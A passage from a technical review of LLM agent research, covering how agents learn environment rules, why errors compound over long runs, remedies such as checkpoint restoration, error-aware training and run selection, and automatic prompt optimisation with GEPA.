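An agent's score may rise after training on predictions even if it understands the environment no better, because any further training can change its behavior. Che and colleagues tested this with a different method, from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, which rewards the model for predictions that resemble the true next observation. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B on the true observations, another on real observations taken from the wrong moments, and a third with rewards assigned by coin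 toss. The table gives the results in ALFWorld, in percent, with the valid actions listed in the prompt.

| Training | Correct predictions | Steps with no executed action | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 63.3 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 19.4 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Wrong observations | 27.3 | 14.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Coin toss | 52.8 | 19.5 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

The version trained on wrong observations predicted much worse than the untrained model but succeeded three times as often, so most of the improvement did not come from knowing what actions do. Some of it probably came from avoiding failed actions, since the table shows far fewer of them in all three trained versions. The trained versions also considered more alternatives in their reasoning and got stuck in loops less often.

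This seems to contradict the SPA experiments, in which false coordinates and uncorrected predictions did harm. However, language models are familiar with ALFWorld but not Sokoban, and the training methods also differ. Correct information may matter mainly when the model doesn't already have it. Nobody has yet run the coin-toss comparison on SPA's games.

Good prediction is not enough for success either. In ScienceWorld, the simulated laboratory, training on true observations raised the share of correct predictions from 36.7% to 71.7%, but the agent succeeded in only 1.7% of runs. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) suggests training the agent on what it needs to make decisions. The method has the agent state what it understands about the environment and what it is unsure of, then builds training examples around those statements. The Qwen models tested did better with this method than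 with training to predict observations.

### Adapting without training the model

Chen, Liu and colleagues address the two misunderstandings separately, and leave the model's weights unchanged. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

For format, they add a small vector δ just before the model chooses its next token. At that point the model has computed a list of numbers H, which a matrix W turns into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The adapted scores are:

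(H + δ)Wᵀ = HWᵀ + δWᵀ

The vector δ starts at zero for each task. Before each action, the method measures how well the model predicts the text already in its input, including the current page, and moves δ one small step in the direction that improves the prediction. If the page contains "Go" and "dest_field", those words become more likely in the agent's next action.

In the equation, δ adds the same amount to a token's score wherever the token appears. It can make "Go" more likely, but it can't help the agent learn when to click the button. The gains were small, as one might expect. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 17% to 18% on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, and from 18.5% to 20% on a test of function calling. On τ-bench, it rose from 21.6% to 25.2% on airline tasks and from 43.3% to 44.9% on retail tasks. The method adds only about 3% to the response time, but it requires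 access to the model's internals.

For rules, the agent explores each website before it receives any task:

1. A language model invents ten kinds of visitor, such as a first-time user who searches for a flight without choosing a date.
2. An agent plays each visitor for up to 30 steps.
3. After every action, a model writes down what changed, for example that clicking "Go" opens a calendar. The agent sees these notes and looks for something it has not yet tried.
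4. Another model deletes the obvious and repeated rules. On WebArena, between 18 and 53 of 334 rules per site remained.
5. The remaining rules go into the agent's prompt for every later task on that site.

Exploring one site took about 7 million tokens. In the best-known result, GPT-4.1's success rate on WebArena's multi-site tasks rose from 2% to 23%. There are only 48 such tasks, so the number of successes rose from about one to about eleven. The other results for GPT-4.1 are mixed.

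| Website | Tasks | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 187 | 37% | 33% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 31% | 27% |
| GitLab | 180 | 48% | 45% |
| Map | 109 | 28% | 31% |
| Reddit | 106 | 29% | 42% |
| Multi-site | 48 | 2% | 23% |

The rules lowered the success rate on the three sites with the most tasks. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that these sites mostly behave as the model predicts, so the rules do little except lengthen the prompt. They report that the rules raised GPT-4.1's overall success rate from 30% to 35%, but weighting the figures in the table by the number of tasks gives 33.8% without rules and 34.6% with them. The same calculation reproduces the published averages for the other two models, so at least one of GPT-4.1's baseline figures is probably wrong.

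The 2% is also surprisingly low, given that GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, solved 12% of the multi-site tasks with or without the rules. GPT-4.1 may therefore have improved partly because it recovered from some unrelated problem that the paper doesn't identify.

The evidence for the method is more consistent elsewhere. Rules raised GPT-4o mini's score from 12% to 18% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 17% to 20% on WebArena as a whole, and GPT-4.1's from 55.5% to 64% on function calling. The two smaller models did at least as well with rules they had gathered themselves as with rules gathered by a stronger model. Adding the vector to the rules did not reliably improve scores further. This kind of exploration is suitable only where trying things out is safe, as it is on a copied website but not on a real shop's administration page.

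### New maps and longer routes

An agent that understands the rules of a new environment can still fail because the task is longer than those it has practised. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, separated failures of understanding from failures caused by length. They trained small models from scratch to give the shortest route between two points on a grid map, as a series of compass directions. The models found more than 90% of routes on maps where they had never practised this task, as long as the routes were no longer than those in training. On longer routes, success fell to 77% for 21 to 30 steps and 53% for 31 to 40 steps.

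The obvious explanation is that a longer route offers more chances for a mistake. To check it, the researchers cut each long route into two parts of familiar length and gave the model each part as a separate problem. For the longest routes, it solved both parts 79.6% of the time. But even when it could solve both, it found the whole route only 58.9% of the time. Adding the 6.1% of cases in which it found the whole route despite failing on a part gives the overall rate:

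0.796 × 0.589 + 0.061 ≈ 0.530

So most of the loss came from combining the parts. Taking the best of ten attempts raised the success rate, but it still fell as routes got longer. Adding slightly longer routes, about 1% of the training examples, raised success on 30-step routes to almost 90%. Adding shorter routes helped little, and adding much longer ones did harm.

These models had to write the whole route at once, without reasoning or seeing where each move led, whereas an agent can correct its course after every observation. They had also already trained on random walks across all of the "new" maps, so the maps were not completely unknown. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply a familiar rule to a place it knows about, but not that it can work out the rules of an unknown place.

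When an agent fails a long task in a new environment, a tester can start it from a correct halfway state to see whether it can finish, then test the first half alone. An agent that can complete each half but not the whole task probably understands the environment and fails because the task is long.

### Tracing invented page elements inside a model

The tests above examine behavior, but Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, 2026) looked inside a model for the cause of one format error. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on live websites, gave it a list of the available actions at every step, and told it in capital letters to use nothing else. Even so, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. Asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist, when it could have clicked "Shop".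 The invented elements often had names such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore", which fit the agent's plan but not the page.

The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict these errors. Before the model wrote anything, the probe distinguished invented actions from valid ones with an AUC of 0.80. This means that, given one of each, it would rate the invented action as more likely to be invented 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the model is often inclined towards an invented element before it writes out any reasoning.

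They then shifted the model's activity in the direction that the probe associated with valid actions. This corrected 85% of the invented actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. If those rates held for all the actions in the study, the number of invented ones would fall from about 675 to about 200. A corrected action exists on the page but may still be wrong for the task. A harness that has the list of valid actions can also catch every invented one by checking against it, so the experiment is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

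This diagnosis is incomplete. Aghzal and colleagues could not find a small set of components responsible for the error, and their best attempt at adjusting selected parts of the model fixed only 8.9% of the invented actions. Scrambling the action list made the word "Search" much less likely in the cases they examined, so the list contributes to the error, but they couldn't tell which of its features mattered. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its history instead of from the list.

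A natural next experiment is to compare two runs that differ in one detail. To see whether the agent would invent an action, the researchers removed the valid one it had chosen. It invented one only 38% of the time, and the two runs were usually on different pages one step later, so comparing them further was meaningless.

The probe depended on the prompt's format. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format, the probe's predictions became much worse and shifting the model's activity lost much of its effect. The probe had therefore learned something about this prompt's format as well as whatever it had learned about invented actions.

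## Keeping early errors from causing later ones

An agent that understands its environment still makes mistakes, and over a long run even a low error rate adds up. If every step has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a 28-step run contains no error is:

0.97²⁸ ≈ 0.43

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model to ask how long a task an agent can finish. If p is the accuracy per step, the chance of an error-free run falls to s after about this many steps:

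H = ln s ÷ ln p

If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, its chance of completing a task without an error falls to one half after 23 steps. At 99% accuracy, this happens after 69 steps, so cutting the error rate to a third triples the length of task the agent can manage. This calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant during a run and that the agent never corrects an error, neither of which is true of real agents.

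### Errors come in clusters

In software runs from the TRAVERSE benchmark, Rahman and colleagues found that a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

If the rates for software agents held throughout a run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. About 43% of 28-step runs would have no errors, compared with 25% if errors were independent at the same average rate, because the errors cluster in fewer runs. Once a software agent goes wrong, it takes an average of 1.7 wrong steps in a row, and a terminal agent takes 2.4.

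Difficult tasks could make errors cluster even if no error caused the next. Suppose that an agent gets 60% of steps wrong in one run out of twenty and 2% wrong in all the others, and that no step affects the next. Pooled, these runs would have a 38% error rate after a wrong step and 3% after a correct one, almost the same as in the software data.

An error can cause later errors in several ways. It can damage the environment, for example by deleting a file the agent needs. It can leave a false conclusion in the agent's history, which later steps build on. Or the record of the failure may itself make another failure more likely, even if the environment is undamaged and the history contains no false conclusions. To test this last possibility, an experiment has to change only the record.

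### Models that see their own errors make more of them

Sinha and colleagues ran such an experiment with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each of many common words. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If "river" is worth 30 and "table" is worth −12, the correct totals are 30 and 18, but a model that answers 31 and then 19 is marked wrong only on the first turn.

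The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half its runs.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the models did worse on turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the input lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy on turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after 100 turns when the earlier answers were correct, but they also got worse when those answers contained errors.

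Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from the model's tendency to continue patterns in its input, the same cause Schmied and colleagues suspect for frequency bias. Asking the models to check their answers only partly solved the problem. Removing old turns from the input worked better.

### Reasoning protects a model in some cases

Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or removing their earlier reasoning from the input may have helped.

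Reasoning models are less well protected against errors about the problem they are working on. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems with incorrect draft solutions and told them to check each draft before writing their own solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
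|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 |

When given a wrong draft, the strongest models lost little or no accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B lost almost two thirds. Stating in the prompt that the draft was wrong did not restore performance. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Two Nemotron models recovered in such cases and sometimes did better than with no draft.

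When models had a wrong draft of a number puzzle solution in front of them, their new answers were closer in structure to that draft than answers written without it. So a model can reject a solution and still follow its approach. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answer, its accuracy fell from round to round, while a majority vote among independent answers improved accuracy.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that even if a model does well on a problem when the input contains no wrong answers, it may not do well once they are added. For Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on a problem without them correlated only weakly (0.30) with accuracy after two wrong answers, and not at all with accuracy after ten. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation after two wrong answers was 0.73.

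The two kinds of test resemble different moments in an agent's run. A reasoning agent may be able to ignore an old mistake about something it has finished, but an agent on its fourth attempt to fix the same bug is more like the models with the wrong drafts.

### The same test on an agent

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured the effect in ALFWorld, the simulated household. They define error token density as the share of a run's history taken up by failed actions and the resulting error messages:

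error token density = tokens in failed actions and their error messages ÷ all tokens in the history

Density is the share of tokens in an agent's history taken up by rejected commands and the replies to them. Qwen3-8B solved 40.1% of tasks when the density at the end of the run was zero, and 6.7% when it was 40% or more. Harder tasks produce more errors and are also more likely to end in failure, so this difference does not show that the text itself did harm.

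The researchers then took unfinished runs and inserted failed turns that left the household unchanged. For comparison, they inserted the same number of neutral turns with a matching token count. In both cases, the agent continued from the same state with the same number of actions left. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, for insertions made a quarter of the way and halfway through a run.

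| Turns inserted | Failed turns (quarter / half) | Neutral turns (quarter / half) | Extra loss from failures (quarter / half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 / −4.3 | −0.9 / −2.3 | 3.8 / 2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7 / −6.0 | −3.8 / −3.0 | 1.9 / 3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 / −8.8 | −5.6 / −5.9 | 2.6 / 2.9 |

The record of errors lowers performance by a modest 1.9 to 3.8 points, and the loss doesn't clearly grow with the number of failures. With three inserted turns, about two thirds of the loss comes from the extra text alone. Three repetitions of the quarter-way test gave similar results, but they used the same tasks, so they provide little evidence of how the effect would vary on other tasks.

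Wang and colleagues also compare runs with and without errors across 15 combinations of model and environment, including mathematics with code and questions about charts. Some of these figures are inconsistent. On the chart questions, Claude Sonnet 4 has an overall success rate of 79.9%, but only 39.5% in runs with errors and 60.5% in runs without. Runs in which the model used no tools count only towards the overall rate and could explain part of the gap. But the two lower figures add up to exactly 100, as do the corresponding figures for Gemini 3 Flash, so they may be shares of something else, entered in the wrong column. The ALFWorld figures are consistent, and the controlled experiments on ALFWorld are better evidence than these comparisons.

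### What the remedies achieved

Developers can clean up the history, undo the damage, train the agent to make fewer errors or recover from them, or run the agent several times and keep the best result.

| Remedy | Compared with | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one failed turn | The same run, unchanged | ALFWorld | 2.0 to 2.5 points higher |
| Restore an earlier state | Carrying on | 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 | 62.2% → 87.8% |
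| Reward valid actions in training | Rewarding success only | ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 31.2% → 41.2% |
| Train on recoveries | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Two tool-use benchmarks, Qwen3-8B | 41.3% → 45.4% |
| Choose among finished runs | A single run | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% → 90.2% |
| Choose among finished runs | A single run | SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% → 78.0% |

The gains do not rank the remedies, because the tasks, models and comparisons all differ.

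### Deleting failed turns, and when to keep them

Deleting failed turns requires only a change to the harness. When Wang and colleagues deleted the latest failed turn from a run, the success rate rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points. Deleting the last two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points, but that test could only use runs with at least two failures, so the two results come from different sets of runs. Deletion also shortens the history, and the researchers did not delete neutral turns for comparison, so the shorter history may explain some of the gain.

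ALFWorld is a favorable place to try deleting error messages, because its message, "Nothing happens", contains almost no information. Deleting a message that names a missing package would do more harm, since the agent might try the same command again. Error messages and failing tests also let software agents recover from mistakes they have overlooked. A message is worth keeping if it would change the agent's next choice. Repeats of the same message add nothing, and a message about a problem the agent has since fixed can usually be deleted.

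A harness can also keep only the useful part of a failed attempt. Cheng and colleagues tested a version in which the model writes a strategy before seeing the draft, then keeps only the draft's correct and useful steps. On the competition problems in the table above, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 20.5% to 45.8%, still short of the 58.6% it reached with no draft. The filtering depends on the model's judgment of what is correct, and it at least doubles the computation required.

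### Restoring an earlier state

If an agent deletes a file by mistake, removing the mistake from its history does not restore the file. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and workspace files every time the model makes a decision. The agent gets one tool that lists the checkpoints and another that returns to a chosen one. Before going back, it has to write a note about what went wrong and what to try instead. The harness then restores both the files and the context, and adds the note.

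The main test was MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks that the same researchers built. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, which the agent cannot see in full. When the agent submits its work, it learns only the first requirement it has not met. A run ends in failure after five consecutive submissions fail on the same requirement. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

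| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0 | 43.1 |
| Carry on, with a monitor that blocks unsafe actions | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| AgentRewind | 87.8 | 51.2 |

In one task, the agent had to repair a library for astronomical image files and catalog a set of images without changing six deliberately broken files. GPT-5.4 mini repaired the library, then ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. It tried to continue by creating new broken files, but their contents did not match the originals. Starting over restored the originals but lost the repairs, and 26 fresh attempts all failed. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before it ran the catalog program, kept the repairs and succeeded with the correct setting.

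A separate experiment started from the final states of 50 failed runs. Starting from identical copies of each state, GPT-5.4 completed 8% of the tasks when it simply continued and 30% when it used AgentRewind. In both cases, the prompt reported the repeated failure and asked for a different approach.

MettleBench suits this remedy well because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, and because the agent can tell from the feedback when it is stuck. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents solved 83.1% with AgentRewind and 78.7% by carrying on, a difference of four tasks. They solved 70.8% by starting again.

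#### When restoring fails

An agent that returns to an earlier state without learning anything is likely to make the same choice again. When Zhuang and colleagues removed the notes, GPT-5.4 solved 51.2% of the MettleBench tasks, fewer than when it carried on. Restoring only the files or only the context also works badly. The agent solved 65.9% of the tasks when only the files were restored. It solved 43.9% when only the context was restored, because its history no longer matched its workspace.

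An agent restarted from a checkpoint where it had already misread the task will probably produce the same plan again, even if its files are good. A note that describes the mistaken assumption is more useful than one that records only the failed command.

Restoring cannot undo anything outside the workspace, such as an email, a payment or a change to an online database. AgentRewind does not repeat actions from before the checkpoint, so it will not send an earlier email twice. But restoring removes any email sent after the checkpoint from the agent's history, so the agent may send another unless the note mentions the first. Checking such actions beforehand is safer than restoring afterwards, but the check has to be accurate. The monitor in the table above blocked so much that GPT-5.4 solved barely half as many tasks as it did without it.

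Someone or something also has to notice that the run has gone wrong. In MettleBench, the agent finds out when its submission is rejected. Many failing runs give no such signal, and an agent that believes it has succeeded has no reason to go back.

### Training the agent to avoid failed actions

Wang and colleagues propose a training method, Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping (TFAS), that aims to keep errors out of the history in the first place. It extends GRPO, which compares several runs of the same task. TFAS calculates one advantage from success and another from the share of the agent's actions that the environment could execute, then combines them:

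advantage = (1 − λ) × success advantage + λ × validity advantage

Suppose one of four runs succeeds. Its success advantage is 1.73, and each failed run's is −0.58. Valid actions make up 90% of the actions in the successful run and one failed run, and 50% in the other two. The mean is 70% and the standard deviation is 20 points, so the validity advantage is 1 for the first two runs and −1 for the others. With λ = 0.17, the value used in ALFWorld, the combined advantages are 1.61 for the successful run, −0.31 for the failed run with mostly valid actions and −0.65 for the other two. If all four runs had failed, ordinary GRPO would have provided no learning signal, but TFAS would still favor the two with higher shares of valid actions.

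The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, in percent.

| Training | Runs solved | Runs with an error | Solved among runs with an error | Error token density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 27.0 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Success only | 31.2 | 18.3 | 21.0 | 8.7 |
| Success and validity added as one reward | 33.6 | 18.0 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| TFAS | 41.2 | 15.8 | 52.4 | 2.8 |

TFAS scored 42.1% and 40.8% in two further repetitions. It also had the highest success rate and the lowest error token density in five other combinations of model and environment, though its gains over rewarding success alone were smaller, at 3.3 to 6.5 points.

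After TFAS, the agent made errors in fewer ALFWorld runs, and it was far more likely to succeed when it did make one. Its success rate in runs without errors did not contribute to the gain, since the table implies that it was about 39% after TFAS, compared with 40% before any training. So TFAS seems to have taught the agent to recover from errors, although the reward only measures how often actions are valid.

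The comparison may overstate the method's benefit. Training on success alone did not improve the agent, whereas Xi and colleagues saw gains of at least 15 points in the environments where they trained. The ALFWorld training lasted only 23 steps, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap. An agent can also raise its share of valid actions by taking harmless but useless ones. Setting λ too high lowered accuracy in a test on chart questions.

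### Training the agent to recover

Some mistakes produce no error message. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to set a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. The agent correctly converted this to 2,857.14 US dollars but set the limit to 20,000, and the system accepted the number. Deleting failed turns would not have removed this mistake, because no turn had failed, and a reward for valid actions would have counted the step as good. The agent noticed the mistake in its next round of reasoning and corrected the limit.

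Such recoveries are rare without special training. Li and Cai used GPT-5.6 Terra to judge Qwen3-8B's runs on two benchmarks of conversations involving tool use. The judge found errors in 84% of runs, and the agent later corrected only 19% of the wrong steps.

One method that takes little compute is to insert artificial errors into examples and train a model to fix them. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* and found no significant improvement, even on simple tasks. Models that caught their own mistake often repeated it. The artificial errors differed from the ones the models made themselves, and training on them did not prepare the models well to correct their own.

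Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Its accuracy with real wrong drafts rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one set of competition problems but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on another. It also became worse at using correct drafts.

ReflectPO uses the agent's own mistakes:

1. The agent attempts a task several times.
2. The method looks for places where attempts with the same beginning diverge and end with different rewards, and for places where an attempt goes in a circle.
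3. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider.
4. The agent continues from the saved state after the mistake, with the hint in its input.
5. The new actions become more probable if the new ending earns a higher reward than the original, and less probable if it earns a lower one.

The hint is left out of the input during the weight update, so the agent learns to make the correction without it.

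Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 39.6% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for Reinforce++, an ordinary reinforcement-learning method. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 33.2% to 36.6%. Part of the gain came from assigning credit to individual actions more precisely. With that change alone, and no recovery runs, Qwen3-8B reached 43.2%.

The agent became only slightly better at recovering from errors. The share of wrong steps it later corrected was 2.5 percentage points higher than with Reinforce++, and the share of runs in which it corrected every error was 2.7 points higher. After training, then, it still left most of its errors uncorrected. Li and Cai also report fewer errors overall, which probably explains part of the higher score.

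### Choosing among finished runs

The last remedy looks for a run in which early errors did not cause later ones, without changing the agent. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to judge each step of a run as correct or incorrect. They had human labels for the steps but no explanations, so they had Gemini 3 Flash write explanations using the labels and kept only those whose verdicts matched every label. Scout first learned to imitate these analyses of 1,904 runs, then trained on its own by reinforcement learning.

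About 91% of the steps were correct, so the second-stage reward had to keep Scout from scoring well by approving every step. If the reward averaged the share of correct steps that Scout recognized and the share of wrong steps that it caught, approving everything would score (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5. For failed runs, the researchers multiplied the two shares instead, which lowers that score to 0. If Scout recognizes 90% of the correct steps and catches half of the wrong ones, the product is 0.45. This product makes up 70% of the reward, and the rest depends on whether Scout's overall verdict on the run is right.

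Scout estimates the probability that each of an agent's runs is correct, and the harness keeps the run with the highest estimate. With about five runs per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same runs instead, the rate was 84.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, with about three runs per task, Scout raised the rate from 75.6% to 78.0%. That gain is small, and the result is only 1.2 points above the 76.8% that Gemini 3.5 Flash solved in a single attempt.

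Scout had trained on runs from earlier experiments with Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, so familiarity with the tasks may have helped it. On BixBench, a biology benchmark it had not trained on, selection raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%.

Selection requires several complete runs for each task, and it cannot help when all of them fail. Each run also needs its own copy of the environment. A developer can discard failed attempts to repair a program, but cannot take back refunds an agent has already sent. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could also monitor a run in progress and stop the agent at its first mistake, but they tested it only on finished runs.

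## Teaching the agent through a learned prompt

Restoring a run or choosing among several runs can rescue the current task, but neither helps the agent with later tasks. A learned prompt carries experience from one task to the next. Developers often write such guidance by hand instead, but it tends to work only for tasks similar to the ones they had in mind.

### Why hand-written prompts fail to carry over

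In the kitchen experiments with ReAct, the two example runs in the prompt always showed the same type of task the agent had to do. ALFWorld has six task types, such as cleaning or heating an object, and they share most of their commands. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) changed the examples and kept the tasks the same. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

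| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the same type as the task | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| One of the same type, one of another | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Two of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Same type, with synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| Same type, with empty phrases in place of the reasoning | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |

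When given two examples of a different task type, all four models failed almost every task. Even examples of a similar task type helped little. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two there.

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct's gains come from examples that resemble the task, not from the reasoning written into them. The claim about examples is well supported, although a single matching example was enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude. The claim about reasoning holds for the GPT models but not for Claude, which lost 27 points when the examples contained no useful reasoning. GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 games per prompt, so their smaller differences could be due to chance.

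These models are old, and newer ones depend less on examples. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared written instructions alone with a method that tunes instructions and examples together. Instructions alone did better on all six tasks with both Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini, and the prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter. They attribute this result to the newer models' ability to follow instructions. ALFWorld was not among the tasks, so this is only indirect evidence about mismatched examples.

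Newer models can still be sensitive to wording. Agrawal and colleagues also searched for harmful prompts and found one that cut GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. The prompt only added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, around a formatting rule. The model ended most answers with the rule's placeholder instead of a number. Few ordinary edits will do that much damage, but a developer cannot tell how well a prompt will work by reading it.

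### Text, notes and trained vectors

Learned instructions usually stay fixed once a search procedure has improved them, whereas notes grow as the agent works. People can read and correct both.

Vectors work differently. A language model turns every token into a vector before processing it. A soft prompt places extra vectors P in front of the vectors for the actual input x, and training adjusts the numbers in P to make the desired output y more probable:

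choose P to maximise the sum of ln p(y | P, x) over the training examples

If the model uses 4,096 numbers per token, a soft prompt of 20 vectors has 81,920 adjustable numbers, while the model itself has billions of weights. The vectors don't have to correspond to any words, so nobody can read what the agent has learned.

Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025) write in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models* that soft prompts can perform nearly as well as fine-tuning. But soft prompts require access to the model's internals, so they can't be used with models that companies offer only through an online interface. The vector that Chen, Liu and colleagues fitted to each new website has the same limitation.

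Lin and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Petrov and colleagues (2024) that a prompt, whether text or vectors, cannot change how the model distributes its attention over the rest of the input. It can only push the attention's output in a fixed direction, which mostly brings out skills the model already has. If so, a learned prompt is a good way to tell a capable model that the button says "Go", but it works poorly for teaching a kind of reasoning the model has never practised.

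### A lesson that transfers and one that does not

Learning from written reflections goes back to *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023). After a failed attempt, the model writes down what went wrong, and the harness adds this text to the input for the next attempt. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, point out that Reflexion retries the same task. The agent starts a new task without its earlier reflections, and many real tasks cannot be repeated.

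The failed kitchen run, in which the agent tried to clean a knife without going to the sink, could produce either of these lessons:

- "There is a knife on countertop 2. Take it to the sink, clean it and put it on countertop 1."
- "An appliance works only when you are standing at it with the object in your hand. If the reply is 'Nothing happens', check both before you try again."

The first lesson is specific to one kitchen. On a second attempt there, it would probably work better than the second lesson, because it also tells the agent where to find the knife. In another kitchen, it sends the agent to a countertop that may be empty. The second lesson applies to any kitchen, and to heating and cooling as well as cleaning. Retrying the failed task cannot show which kind of lesson the agent has learned, so the test has to use a different room.

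### How GEPA edits a prompt

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) looks for lessons that hold across many tasks. It needs a set of practice tasks and a checker, and it works as follows:

1. Divide the practice tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, and start with a simple prompt.
2. Run the agent on a few tasks from the feedback set. Record its reasoning, its tool calls and any text from the checker, such as a compiler's error message.
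3. Show these records and the scores to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the system uses several prompts, edit one at a time.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks, and discard it if the average score has not improved.
5. Otherwise, test it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool of candidates.
6. Pick the next prompt to edit from the candidates that are best on at least one validation task, and repeat until the budget of runs is spent.
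7. Return the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

GEPA can also combine candidates in an optional step. For example, if one series of edits improved the prompt for writing search queries and another improved the prompt for summarising the results, GEPA can create a candidate with both improved prompts.

The unusual part is step 6. Suppose three candidates have these validation scores:

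| Prompt | Clean a knife | Cool a lettuce | Heat an egg | Put away two books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A search that always edits the best prompt would pick A and never build on B, the only prompt that can handle two objects. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well as C on every task and better on one. It keeps A, which leads on three tasks, and B, which leads on one, and picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best prompt.

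Combining candidates was less reliable. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.9 to 52.4. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that, for Qwen, the step came at the wrong point in the search.

### The comparison with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning by GRPO. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA |
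|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: answer questions from several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer: check claims against several documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA: delegate a request without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench: follow precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
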